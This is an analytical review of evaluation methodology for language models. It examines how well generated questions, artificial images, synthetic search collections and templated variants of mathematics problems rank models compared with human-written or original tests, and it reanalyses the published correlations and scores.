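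Grounded tests might predict real work better than fully artificial ones because real documents come with their own distractors. A contract with four clauses about termination, for example, already contains near-matches for a question about one of them. This only helps if the model being tested sees the documents. In a closed-book test like the Louisbourg question, the source document supplies the subject and the correct answer, but the model has no text to search. The generated questions may also differ from the ones people ask. A model writing questions from a passage can borrow its wording and ask about whatever it states most clearly, but a person looking for information hasn't seen the passage yet.

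### Generated and human questions about the same passages

Majurski and Matuszek sampled 100 passages from each of twelve existing datasets that pair passages with human-written questions. Thirteen models wrote new questions about these passages, then answered both the new questions and the human-written ones. When five of the models shared the writing, the rank correlation between scores on the generated and human-written questions was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.61 for open-ended ones. That is a large difference, although Majurski and Matuszek say their findings don't depend on the format. With thirteen models, some of the difference may be chance.

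The correlation depended even more on which model wrote the questions. For multiple-choice questions, it was 0.92 with Llama-4-Maverick and 0.25 with the small Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100 per cent, and the Pearson correlation with accuracy on the human-written questions fell to 0.28 and the rank correlation to 0.75. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the questions were too long and often included enough context to help a model recall the answer. The Louisbourg question, for example, mentions both Cape Breton Island and the approaches to Quebec.

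But using small models to write the questions was a worse problem for ranking than easy questions were. The five models whose questions gave rank correlations below 0.75 all had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Small models also tended to make more mistakes in their answer keys, and harder questions can't make up for those mistakes.

General capability may explain much of the 0.91 correlation between generated and human questions, as another result suggests. Majurski and Matuszek also generated tests from two academic papers, one about robotic prosthetic hands and the other about language model benchmarks. Model rankings on the two tests correlated at 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. Tests on unrelated subjects therefore agreed at least as well as generated and human questions about the same passages did. Generating both tests the same way probably raised their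 agreement, but high correlations like these are not evidence that generated questions measure knowledge of particular documents.

### Why averaging turned 0.30 into 1.00

The researchers behind *YourBench* generated new versions of seven subjects in the MMLU exam from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. They tested eight models on the original and generated questions. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was 0.30. When they averaged each model's scores over the seven subjects, it was 1.00. (The main text says that the second figure rests on seven points, but the appendix says eight. Eight must be right, because each point is one model.)

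The scores of three of the models, in per cent, show where the difference comes from:

| Model | Social science, original | Social science, generated | Virology, original | Virology, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 92.0 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama3 8B | 84.6 | 49.1 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Llama2 7B | 58.2 | 34.2 | 41.6 | 37.7 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the relative difficulty of the subjects changes. Social science was easier than virology in the original exam and harder in the generated version. The correlation across all 56 points therefore includes many comparisons between scores in different subjects, which nobody choosing a model would make. For instance, Llama2 7B scored slightly higher in social science than Llama3 70B did in virology on the original exam, but their scores on the generated version were 34.2 and 62.1. Averaging over subjects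 cancels out these differences in difficulty because every model gets the same mixture of easy and hard subjects.

It is more useful to compare the models within one subject at a time, which gives rank correlations of 0.81 for astronomy, 0.88 for social science, 0.92 for virology and 0.93 for world religions. The figure of 0.30 therefore greatly understates how well the generated test works for choosing a model, but it does reflect a real problem with using the test to find a model's weak subjects. For example, Llama3 70B's results on the generated test suggest that it knows more about virology than about social science, while its results on the original exam suggest the opposite.

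The perfect correlation is too optimistic. The eight models range from Llama2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, and nearly any exam would put Llama2 7B last. Elsewhere the gaps are tiny. Averaging the published subject scores puts Qwen1 72B ahead of Qwen2.5 7B by 0.2 points on the generated questions, but the standard error of each average is about one point. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly and rank the two models in opposite orders on the two tests. The generated questions were also compared with another exam, not with work on documents.

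### Swapping real images for artificial ones

None of these studies gave the same models a fully artificial version of the test. *Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) came close, using pictures. It started from photographs that people had annotated with a scene graph, a list of the objects in the picture, their attributes and how they relate to each other. A program fills in a template, such as a question about an object's colour, and reads the answer off the graph. The study also generated artificial pictures, whose contents are known because a program put them there. Some are grids of four or nine separate objects, and others are three-dimensional scenes of objects on a table.

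Across 18 models, scores on photographs correlated at 0.85 with scores on the grids and at 0.79 with scores on the table scenes. Scores on the two kinds of artificial picture correlated with each other at 0.99, so random noise in the artificial tests can't explain their weaker correlations with the photograph scores. The table scenes look somewhat more realistic than the grids, with proper lighting and shadows, but they predicted the photograph scores no better.

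The differences of 0.14 and 0.20 in correlation may come partly from the questions, because each kind of picture has its own set of question templates, and relations such as "riding" come up in the photographs. When Zhang and colleagues compared scores for the same skill across different kinds of picture, the rank correlations were mostly between 0.77 and 0.94. The whole benchmark had an average correlation of 0.77 with other vision benchmarks. Scores on the artificial pictures therefore predicted results on photographs only a little better than one vision test predicts another.

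### Test collections for search engines

Researchers who study search engines have compared generated and real questions most directly. They evaluate a search engine with a test collection, a set of documents, queries and judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. For *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,000 passages and removed those that make little sense alone, such as a passage about an unnamed "she". GPT-4 and a smaller model, T5, then wrote queries that the remaining passages would answer. Professional assessors reviewed 97 of the queries and kept 31. The researchers ranked 31 search systems from a public competition on the queries that were kept, then compared this ranking with the one from 51 real queries.

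The agreement between the rankings of systems on generated and real queries depended almost entirely on which passages counted as relevant. When human assessors judged relevance to the generated queries, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.82, which means about 91 per cent of pairs of systems were in the same order in both. When only the passage used to generate the query counted as relevant, tau fell to 0.16. The assessors had found an average of about 19 perfectly relevant passages per generated query, so systems lost marks for returning any of the other 18 first.

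Planting answers in real material has a serious problem, because the evaluator knows that the source passage answers the question but not whether other passages do too. She can rule that out in a haystack of sentences about grass because she wrote all of it. Factual questions suffer less, since a date such as 1757 is the right answer whichever page the model learned it from.

Rahmani and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge the passages, and tau rose to 0.86. GPT-4 agreed only moderately with the assessors about individual passages, but its mistakes affected most systems in similar ways. Tau was similar in *SynDL* (2024), a larger collection with GPT-4's judgments, at 0.86 and 0.83 on two versions of the same measure. *STCALIR* (2026), a collection of Algerian legal texts, compares human labels with partly automatic ones for 11 search systems and reports taus from 0.82 to 0.89, so only three to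 five of the 55 pairs of systems changed order.

The agreement is weaker among the top-ranked systems, which matter most to a buyer. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reanalyses the *SynDL* data with correlations that give more weight to the top ranks. These correlations were much lower than tau, and the paper concludes that the automatic judgments fail to identify the best systems.

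### When the answering model changes

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from whatever a search engine returns. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether generated questions can rank RAG systems. The study used two public datasets and two from the software company Pega. The questions in the Pega datasets came from real users of the company's internal assistants. Each dataset had about 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 from the documents.

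One experiment varied only the retriever, the part that searches for passages. It returned one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum for how well they matched the question. These four set-ups ranked in mostly the same order on generated questions as on human ones. The average tau was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, a word-overlap measure similar to ROUGE, and 0.67 with a measure of similarity in meaning.

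The other experiment kept the retriever fixed and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The models' rankings on the generated questions differed substantially from their rankings on the human ones. Tau was often low and sometimes negative, and where it was negative, the generated questions tended to favour the models that did worse on the human ones.

The retriever experiment was probably the easier test to pass, because systems that received more passages generally did better on both kinds of question, and almost any sensible set of questions would show that. Even so, the rankings from the two kinds of question barely agreed on context precision, which checks whether the useful passages are near the top of the search results (average tau 0.08). The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, whatever the set-up, while most of the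 human question sets needed more than one passage. Real users ask vaguer questions than the generated ones, which might ask which award a named actor won at a particular festival in 2009.

van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the simpler questions also explain the disagreement about answering models, since a vague question leaves more room for models to differ in style. They also suspect that GPT-4o's questions favour GPT-4o. Their evidence is limited, with five models and a deliberately basic method of writing questions that had no filtering. But comparing models is what most people want a synthetic score for, and here the documents were real and the rankings still didn't hold.

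### Bias towards the question writer

A model may have an advantage over other models on a test it wrote. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this mainly in machine translation. A model's scores were inflated when it wrote the test texts and when it graded the answers, and more so when it did both. The bias was large enough that each model ranked itself first, contrary to the consensus of the others. More varied source texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally do better on benchmarks they have written.

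Other researchers looked for this bias and didn't find it. For *DevBench* (2026), a test of writing code, models from three companies each generated 684 candidate tasks. After adjusting for factors such as programming language and solution length, *DevBench* found no significant advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the task. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), where models look for the part of a text that doesn't belong, none of four model families scored highest on its own benchmark.

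Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A translation can be good in many styles, and a grader can give higher scores to its own style, while code either passes its tests or doesn't. If this is right, an evaluator can avoid most of the bias by asking questions with short, checkable answers and using a grader unrelated to the models being tested.

Search engines fall somewhere in between. Rahmani and colleagues found little sign in 2024 that GPT-4's queries favoured systems built on GPT models. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined the same competition and concluded that the queries did favour those systems. The effect was small. On NDCG, a common measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1, the paper's statistical model estimates that scores were about 0.21 higher when GPT-4 was the judge.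 GPT-based systems gained a further 0.018, which could easily be chance. On another measure their extra gain was 0.032, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4's lenient judging therefore raised scores far more than it changed the ranking of the systems.

### Bias towards easy passages

Even an impartial model doesn't select questions the way users do. The filters remove passages that are hard to understand out of context, and the models tend to write questions about clear, self-contained facts. In *YourBench*, 96 per cent of the questions by OpenAI's o3-mini were valid, the highest share of any model, but they were among the least varied because it kept to routine questions. Qwen2.5 32B's questions covered far more of the documents' content, but fewer of them, 81 per cent, were valid. An evaluator who selects only for validity will therefore tend to get a narrow test.

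Generating a question from a passage also guarantees that the documents contain an answer, so a model doesn't have to detect when one is missing, just as it doesn't when retrieving a planted pass key. Van Elburg and colleagues also kept only answerable human questions, so even their comparison with real users doesn't show which models report that the documents lack an answer.

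## Templated variants of mathematics problems

An evaluator can test a model on a mathematics problem it may have seen before by turning the problem into a template, like the one behind Benny's whale. Filling in the template with values that meet its conditions produces a templated variant, which has different numbers, names or other details but is solved the same way.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of the templates from *GSM-Symbolic*. Somebody can peel a certain number of shrimps a minute and sauté a batch of them in a certain number of minutes, and the question is how long she needs to peel and sauté them all. The answer is

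total / peeled per minute + (total / batch size) × minutes per batch

In the template, a cook peels 4 to 15 shrimp a minute and cooks them in batches of 20 to 50 (in steps of five), with each batch taking 5 to 20 minutes. The total is 60 to 200 shrimp (in steps of ten), and both the peeling rate and the batch size must divide it evenly. For example, if she peels 6 a minute and cooks batches of 30 in 10 minutes each, 120 shrimp take 20 minutes to peel and 40 minutes to cook in four batches, so the answer is 60 minutes. The ranges allow 20,160 combinations of numbers, of which 2,096 meet the conditions.

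### Three ways to change a problem

Drawing new numbers or names for a problem doesn't change the steps of its solution, but adding a clause may. In another problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a further clause giving a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18. Each version takes more steps to solve than the one before. An irrelevant clause adds no steps but may mislead the model. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis for three days, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

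The remaining kind of change looks minor but requires a different method. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, one that can be solved like the original and one that can't. For example, one original problem is to find the chance that three people picked at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the harder version, the three give presentations in order, and the problem is to find the chance that the first and third presenters both sit next to the second, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes solved the old problem instead and answered 1/12.

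Strictly speaking, only new details and irrelevant clauses produce templated variants, because the other changes alter the solution. Researchers have also tried other changes. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the given numbers, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes five versions of each of about 1,050 problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Four versions only change names, and the fifth rewrites the core of the problem.

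### Scores on GSM-Symbolic

The researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic* made 100 templates from GSM8K questions and drew 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions. These are the scores of six of their models, all from 2024, in per cent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
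| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered most scores a little, and changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Adding clauses, whether relevant or irrelevant, often lowered scores a lot.

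Scores also varied between the 50 sets. Gemma's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, a gap that luck alone would produce, though the researchers took it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If Gemma had a 79 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, which would typically put the best and worst of 50 sets about 13 points apart.

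The researchers and their critics also disagree about whether the small drop from new numbers is real. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the spread of scores on the variants. The researchers tested each difference as though the original score were exact, and found nearly all the differences significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied that the original score is also uncertain, since it comes from only 100 questions, and that the differences are no longer significant once this is taken into account. The researchers accept that this result follows from their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a grade-school problem will solve it whatever the names in it, so scores should hardly vary by chance.

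That may fairly describe a perfect reasoner, but the models are not perfect, and the question is whether their scores fell by more than chance would explain. The count of 21 out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly all the models would do better on them.

### VAR-MATH and the all-instances rule

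In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) applied the method to harder questions from the AIME and the AMC, an earlier stage of the same competition. They turned 86 of 100 questions into templates and worked out each answer formula by hand. For example, one question is how many complex numbers satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. The template replaces the 5 with an odd number n from 5 to 25, and the answer is n + 2.

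They drew up to five instances of each problem and reported two scores. One is the average over all instances. The other, which they recommend, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every instance right. These are the results for six of their 13 models, in per cent:

| Model | AMC 2023 original | Average | All instances | AIME 2025 original | Average | All instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
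| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Light-R1-7B | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100.0 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 61.6 |
| o4-mini | 100.0 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the all-instances scores. They report average declines of 47.9 per cent on AMC 2023 and 72.9 per cent on AIME 2025 for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They conclude that some of this training teaches superficial tricks that fail when the numbers change.

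However, the all-instances rule would lower scores even if the numbers in the problem stayed the same. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it five times in a row is p⁵. At p = 0.9 that is 0.59, so the model would fail on five identical copies about four times in ten. The original scores in the table require only one correct answer, so a fairer comparison would require five correct answers to the original as well.

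The average scores can be compared fairly, and they fell much less. Light-R1's score on the AMC questions fell 23.7 points, from 78.6 to 54.9. The new instances accounted for only 2.8 of those points, and the rule accounted for the other 20.9. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 14.2 points from the new instances alone, which is harder to dismiss.

The all-instances score is still useful to someone who needs a calculation to come out right every time. It also indicates how a model's mistakes are distributed. If o4-mini were equally likely to fail on every AIME 2025 instance, its average of 87.0 would give it an all-instances score of about 50. Its actual score was 76.7, so its mistakes were concentrated in a few problems.

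### The order of the models

For choosing between models, what matters is whether these changes alter their order. None of these studies focuses on that, but their published scores make it possible to calculate the rank correlation between original and changed questions:

| Original questions | Change | Models | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | New names and numbers | 20 | 0.99 |
| GSM8K | Irrelevant clause | 20 | 0.97 |
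| MATH | Same method | 18 | 0.99 |
| MATH | Different method | 18 | 0.97 |
| AMC 2023 | New numbers, all instances | 13 | 0.96 |
| AIME 2024 | New numbers, all instances | 13 | 0.99 |
| AIME 2025 | New numbers, all instances | 13 | 0.99 |

(The GSM8K figures leave out five base models, some of whose printed scores repeat those of their instruction-tuned versions.)

These correlations are far above 0.73, Epoch AI's median for pairs of benchmarks. Even adding an irrelevant clause, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, barely changed the models' ranking. This is partly because the models differ so much in strength. The MATH scores, for example, range from 13 to 94 per cent. Among the nine smallest models in that study, scores on the original problems have a correlation of 0.94 with scores on the same-method versions and 0.80 with scores on the different-method ones.

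Changed questions can also distinguish models that score about the same on the originals. The four best models on the original GSM8K questions scored between 93 and 96, which is too close to rank them on 100 questions. With an irrelevant clause added to the questions, their scores ranged from 54 to 77.

Templated variants are therefore very good substitutes for the original exam questions for ranking models. But the originals are also test questions, so these correlations can't show how well variants predict performance in competitions the models haven't seen or in mathematical research.

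### Does a drop show memorisation?

People often take a lower score on variants as proof that a model had memorised the original problems. Huang and colleagues' results provide the best test of this, because 164 of their problems came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. Developers commonly train on the training set and are supposed to avoid training on the test set. If scores fell only because the new numbers made the problems harder, they should fall about equally on both sets.

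On the same-method versions, the 18 models lost an average of 4.2 points on the training problems and 0.1 points on the test problems. MetaMath-13B was the extreme case. It solved 32.3 per cent of the original training problems but only 7.3 per cent of the new versions, while its score on the test problems rose from 5.2 to 7.8 per cent. This is hard to explain except by memorisation. The model ranked 15th of 18 on the original training problems and last on the new versions. Most models showed a much smaller effect, and without MetaMath-13B the average loss on the training problems is 3.0 points.

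On the versions that require a different method, scores fell by an average of 21.0 points for training problems and 18.2 for test problems. Most of this drop therefore has little to do with whether a problem was in the training set, and is probably because the new problems are harder. Huang and colleagues describe a subtler kind of memorisation, in which a model recalls a method and applies it where it no longer works. They read 20 of each model's errors and attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. Twenty errors is a small sample, and deciding why a model made a mistake takes some judgment.

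In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) made variants of 100 Putnam problems and deliberately trained a model until it had largely memorised the originals. Its score on the originals rose from 23 to 80 per cent, and its score on the variants rose from 12 to 33 per cent. Memorisation can therefore produce a large gap between the two scores. But the variant score also almost tripled, so the variants didn't fully protect the test against memorisation. One likely reason is that 63 of the 100 variants change only the wording and the names of variables, so the original answer is still correct.

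Gulati and colleagues also found that untrained models did worse on the variants, and attributed this to contaminated training data. The size of the drop is unclear for the best model, o1-preview, because the abstract gives a relative drop of 46.8 per cent and the results section gives 17 per cent. The larger figure apparently comes from dividing a drop on 100 problems by the score on all 522 problems in the benchmark.

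### Other causes of a drop

Changing the numbers in a problem can make the arithmetic harder. Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024), in *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, changed a problem about sharing 9 pearls among 3 girls into one about 54 pearls and 13 girls. This raised the answer from 55 to about 5 trillion, although they also accepted a formula. On their 25 problems, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent with the ordinary versions and 67 per cent with new and usually larger numbers. *MathConstruct* (2025) made 24 variants of each of ten problems, some trivially small and others impractically large. A Gemini reasoning model solved almost all the smallest variants but did worse as the answers got longer.

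*GSM-Symbolic* anticipated this objection and kept its numbers close to the originals. It also reports that 98.9 per cent of the calculations in Gemma-2-9B's answers were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma's score fell by 8. Harder arithmetic therefore explains only part of Gemma's drop, and it can't explain the much larger drops from added clauses.

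Some templates are faulty. In a lottery problem from Yao and colleagues' paper, Jen picks four numbers from {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10}. The template replaces the 10 with any number up to 20 but leaves the 9 in place, so in one variant she picks from {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 20}. Read literally, that set still has ten members and the answer is still 116, but the answer key gives 786. A model that reads the question carefully is marked wrong and appears to have recalled the original answer. Other templates would let a model pass by memorising the answer, because in three of the paper's eleven sample templates for the AMC, the answer is the same whatever values the generator draws.

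One bad template can noticeably change a model's score because the AIME has so few questions. On AIME 2025, the average scores of the four strongest models fell by between 6.3 and 6.9 points, about two questions' worth. Losses this similar could come from a couple of faulty or unusually hard templates, or from all four models having seen the same original problems. Scores on individual problems could distinguish these explanations, which the averages alone can't do.

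The answer format is less likely to explain a gap in scores between originals and variants, since it is usually the same for both. It could still matter if a variant takes longer to solve, because the answer may then exceed the length limit. Yao and colleagues set the limit for their 7-billion-parameter models at a quarter of the limit for their 32-billion-parameter ones.

Comparing models with people might show whether the changes themselves make a problem harder. Nikolaiev and colleagues gave their problems to 35 Ukrainian students with competition experience and concluded that rewording hurt the models but not the students, though their figures are less clear. An irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 82 to 77 per cent, while the best students' accuracy went from 78 to 64. The students' drop may be chance, since each group saw only one version of each problem, but the result is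 little evidence that irrelevant clauses don't affect people.

### Searching for the hardest variants

Evaluators normally draw variants at random, which could miss the ones that are hardest for a model. Mondorf and colleagues search for these instead. They collect 200 correct answers to variants of one template and record the model's internal activity as it writes them. A new variant counts as difficult if it produces activity far from what was recorded. The search runs for 15 rounds, changing one slot at a time and keeping the 16 most difficult variants found so far.

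On the *GSM-Symbolic* templates, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6 per cent lower across all the explored variants than on the original problems, and 9.7 per cent lower on random variants. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0 and 2.2 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by only 2.3 per cent overall, but it was just 42 per cent on the hardest 5 per cent of the model's variants.

These results show that a model with a good average score can still fail some variants nearly every time, which matters if a failure would have serious consequences. They are a poor guide to average performance, because the search looks for failures, and they can't be used to rank models fairly, because each model gets its own set of variants. They also don't show that the model memorised anything. In the examples Mondorf and colleagues describe, moderately difficult variants mostly led to small arithmetic errors,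 and the most difficult ones to severe mistakes in reasoning.

Training on the hardest variants helped more than training on easier ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score on templates it had not trained on rose from 69 to 83 per cent after training on the hardest variants, and to 73 per cent after training on the easiest of the variants it had failed. The model therefore learned more than the particular templates it trained on, though all the templates came from the same collection of word problems.

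### What reasoning models still lose

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lose fairly few points when the numbers in a problem change. On *GSM-Symbolic*, o1-preview lost 3.3 points and o1-mini gained 1.5. The four strongest models in *VAR-MATH*, all reasoning models from 2025, lost at most 1.8 points on average over the AMC instances, 2.8 to 4.8 on AIME 2024, and 6.3 to 6.9 on AIME 2025.

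Larger drops remained when the new question was misleading or required a different method. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's score by 19 points and o1-mini's by 27. Some of these questions are arguably ambiguous. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. Both models were marked wrong for leaving out the donated items, but a person might well have done the same. On the MATH problems that needed a new method, o1-mini fell from 94.3 to 78.5 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 92.5 to 78.1.

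None of these score tables includes a model newer than mid-2025. Mondorf and colleagues published in May 2026 but tested only older models that don't reason at length. The Putnam scores are also out of date. No model in *Putnam-AXIOM* scored above 42 per cent, while *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) reports that later models solved most of a similar, though probably somewhat easier, set of problems. When the numbers in a problem change, current models' scores may drop less than those of the models tested here, but an evaluator would have to test this. She could ask each original question as many times as she asks its variants, and include some originals that are too recent for the model to have seen. If scores drop just as much between these recent originals and their variants, memorisation isn't the cause.

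## From templated problems to competition and research mathematics

Templated variants rank models much as the original exam questions do, but people often want to know how a model will do on harder mathematics than the test contains. Such a forecast extrapolates in difficulty. The Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, shows what it requires. The chance that a model solves a problem is

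1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the model's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. If a model solves 95 per cent of the problems at one level, a − d is about 2.9. It would solve 49 per cent of problems three units harder, and under 5 per cent of problems six units harder. The score on the easier problems is evidence about a, but a forecaster also needs d for the harder ones, and she can usually estimate that only by watching models attempt them. The formula also assumes that harder problems require more of the same ability, while in mathematics they often require something else.

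### What changes besides difficulty

| Problems | What the model submits | Source of the answer key | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated school problems | A number | Generator | |
| Templated competition problems | A number | Generator | Longer solutions and less familiar methods |
| Fresh final-answer contests | A number | Organisers | Choosing a method for an unseen problem |
| Fresh proof contests | A written proof | Organisers' solution, but others are valid | Every step has to be right |
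| Research-level problems with known answers | A number or formula | The problem's author | Hours or days of a specialist's work |
| Open problems | A proof or disproof | None | Nobody knows whether the statement is true |

A generator has to produce its own answers, so most of its problems have a standard method that always works. Raising the difficulty setting usually adds steps to that method. Contest problems are more often hard because the right method isn't obvious.

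### OMEGA

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested some of these changes separately. They wrote 40 problem generators in six areas, including algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. The problems require about as much mathematical knowledge as the AIME, and each generator has a measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix or the number of letters to arrange.

Sun and colleagues first gave four leading reasoning models of early 2025 the same kinds of problem at rising levels of complexity, with 100 problems at each level. All four models' scores started near perfect and fell towards zero. In one family of problems, about dealing letters into containers, no model succeeded at level 6 even with 32 attempts, although a standard algorithm has to track only 36 cases. Sun and colleagues also examined DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, which takes a long but routine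 calculation. As the problems got harder, calculation fell from about 65 per cent of the model's reasoning to below 40, and guesses about the answer made up a larger share, but the calculations it did carry out were no less accurate.

One of the four models was o4-mini, which solved 93.4 per cent of the AIME 2025 questions in Yao and colleagues' tests. A model can therefore fail a generator's hardest settings and still do very well in a contest that requires similar knowledge. The hardest settings seem to test mainly whether a model will carry out a long procedure, which contest problems rarely require.

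Sun and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 generated problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of problem that this training had not covered.

Some test problems were more complex versions of the training problems. Training on levels 1 and 2 of a logic puzzle raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 at higher ones. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained levels and by 8 at higher ones. After training on levels 1 to 4 of a problem about greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3 per cent.

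Others combined two methods that the model had practised separately. For example, it learned to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Training improved the separate skills a lot, but for almost every pair, the improvement did not carry over to problems that combined them.

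The remaining problems looked familiar but needed a new method. In training, the model might count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. In the test, it has n − 1 copies each of three letters and must count the words of length n. Listing cases quickly becomes unmanageable, but only three of the 3ⁿ possible words are ruled out, the ones that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Accuracy on these problems stayed near zero in most families. The untrained model had done unusually well on the matrix rank problems that needed a new method, and training lowered its accuracy on them.

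A developer who judged this model by its gains on familiar templates would therefore have expected too much of it elsewhere. But the experiment covers only changes to one small model, so it doesn't show whether templated scores rank different models correctly. Some of the new-method problems are also hard. One is the equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which becomes a quadratic in t⁵ if the solver thinks to substitute x = t − 2/t. When a model scores near zero both before and after training, the test can't detect a small improvement in finding new methods.

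### Fresh contests and written proofs

New contests are a natural next step, because a model can't have memorised a problem first published after its training ended. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent contests. Its final-answer problems include the 30 from AIME 2026 and 33 from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT).

Yao and colleagues' scores allow a rough check of whether templated variants predict results on a later, harder contest. For six of their models, the rank correlation between average scores on variants of AMC 2023 and scores on the original AIME 2025 questions is 0.77. With so few models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.97. The three weakest models are in the same order on both tests, but the three strongest are in reverse order. DeepSeek-R1 was a point ahead of o4-mini on the AMC variants and 12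 points behind it on the AIME. The variants had become too easy to separate the best models, so the order of those models on the variants was mostly luck. The AIME questions were also not strictly fresh for every model, since o4-mini came out two months after the contest.

Scores on fresh contests are noisy because the contests are short. Suppose one model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 30 problems, and another has an 85 per cent chance. If their successes are independent and each tries every problem once, the weaker model will finish ahead about 22 per cent of the time and tie another 13 per cent.

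A contest that asks only for a number also gives full credit to a model that spots a pattern in small cases and guesses that it continues. A proof contest gives little credit for that guess without an argument. MathArena's proof contests include the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with six problems marked by human experts and a panel of language models, and the 2025 Putnam, whose official graders marked the solutions. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, another proof contest, in mid-2025 (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

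### FrontierMath and its faulty answers

FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A model can run code while it works. It must submit a short program that returns its answer, and another program checks that answer.

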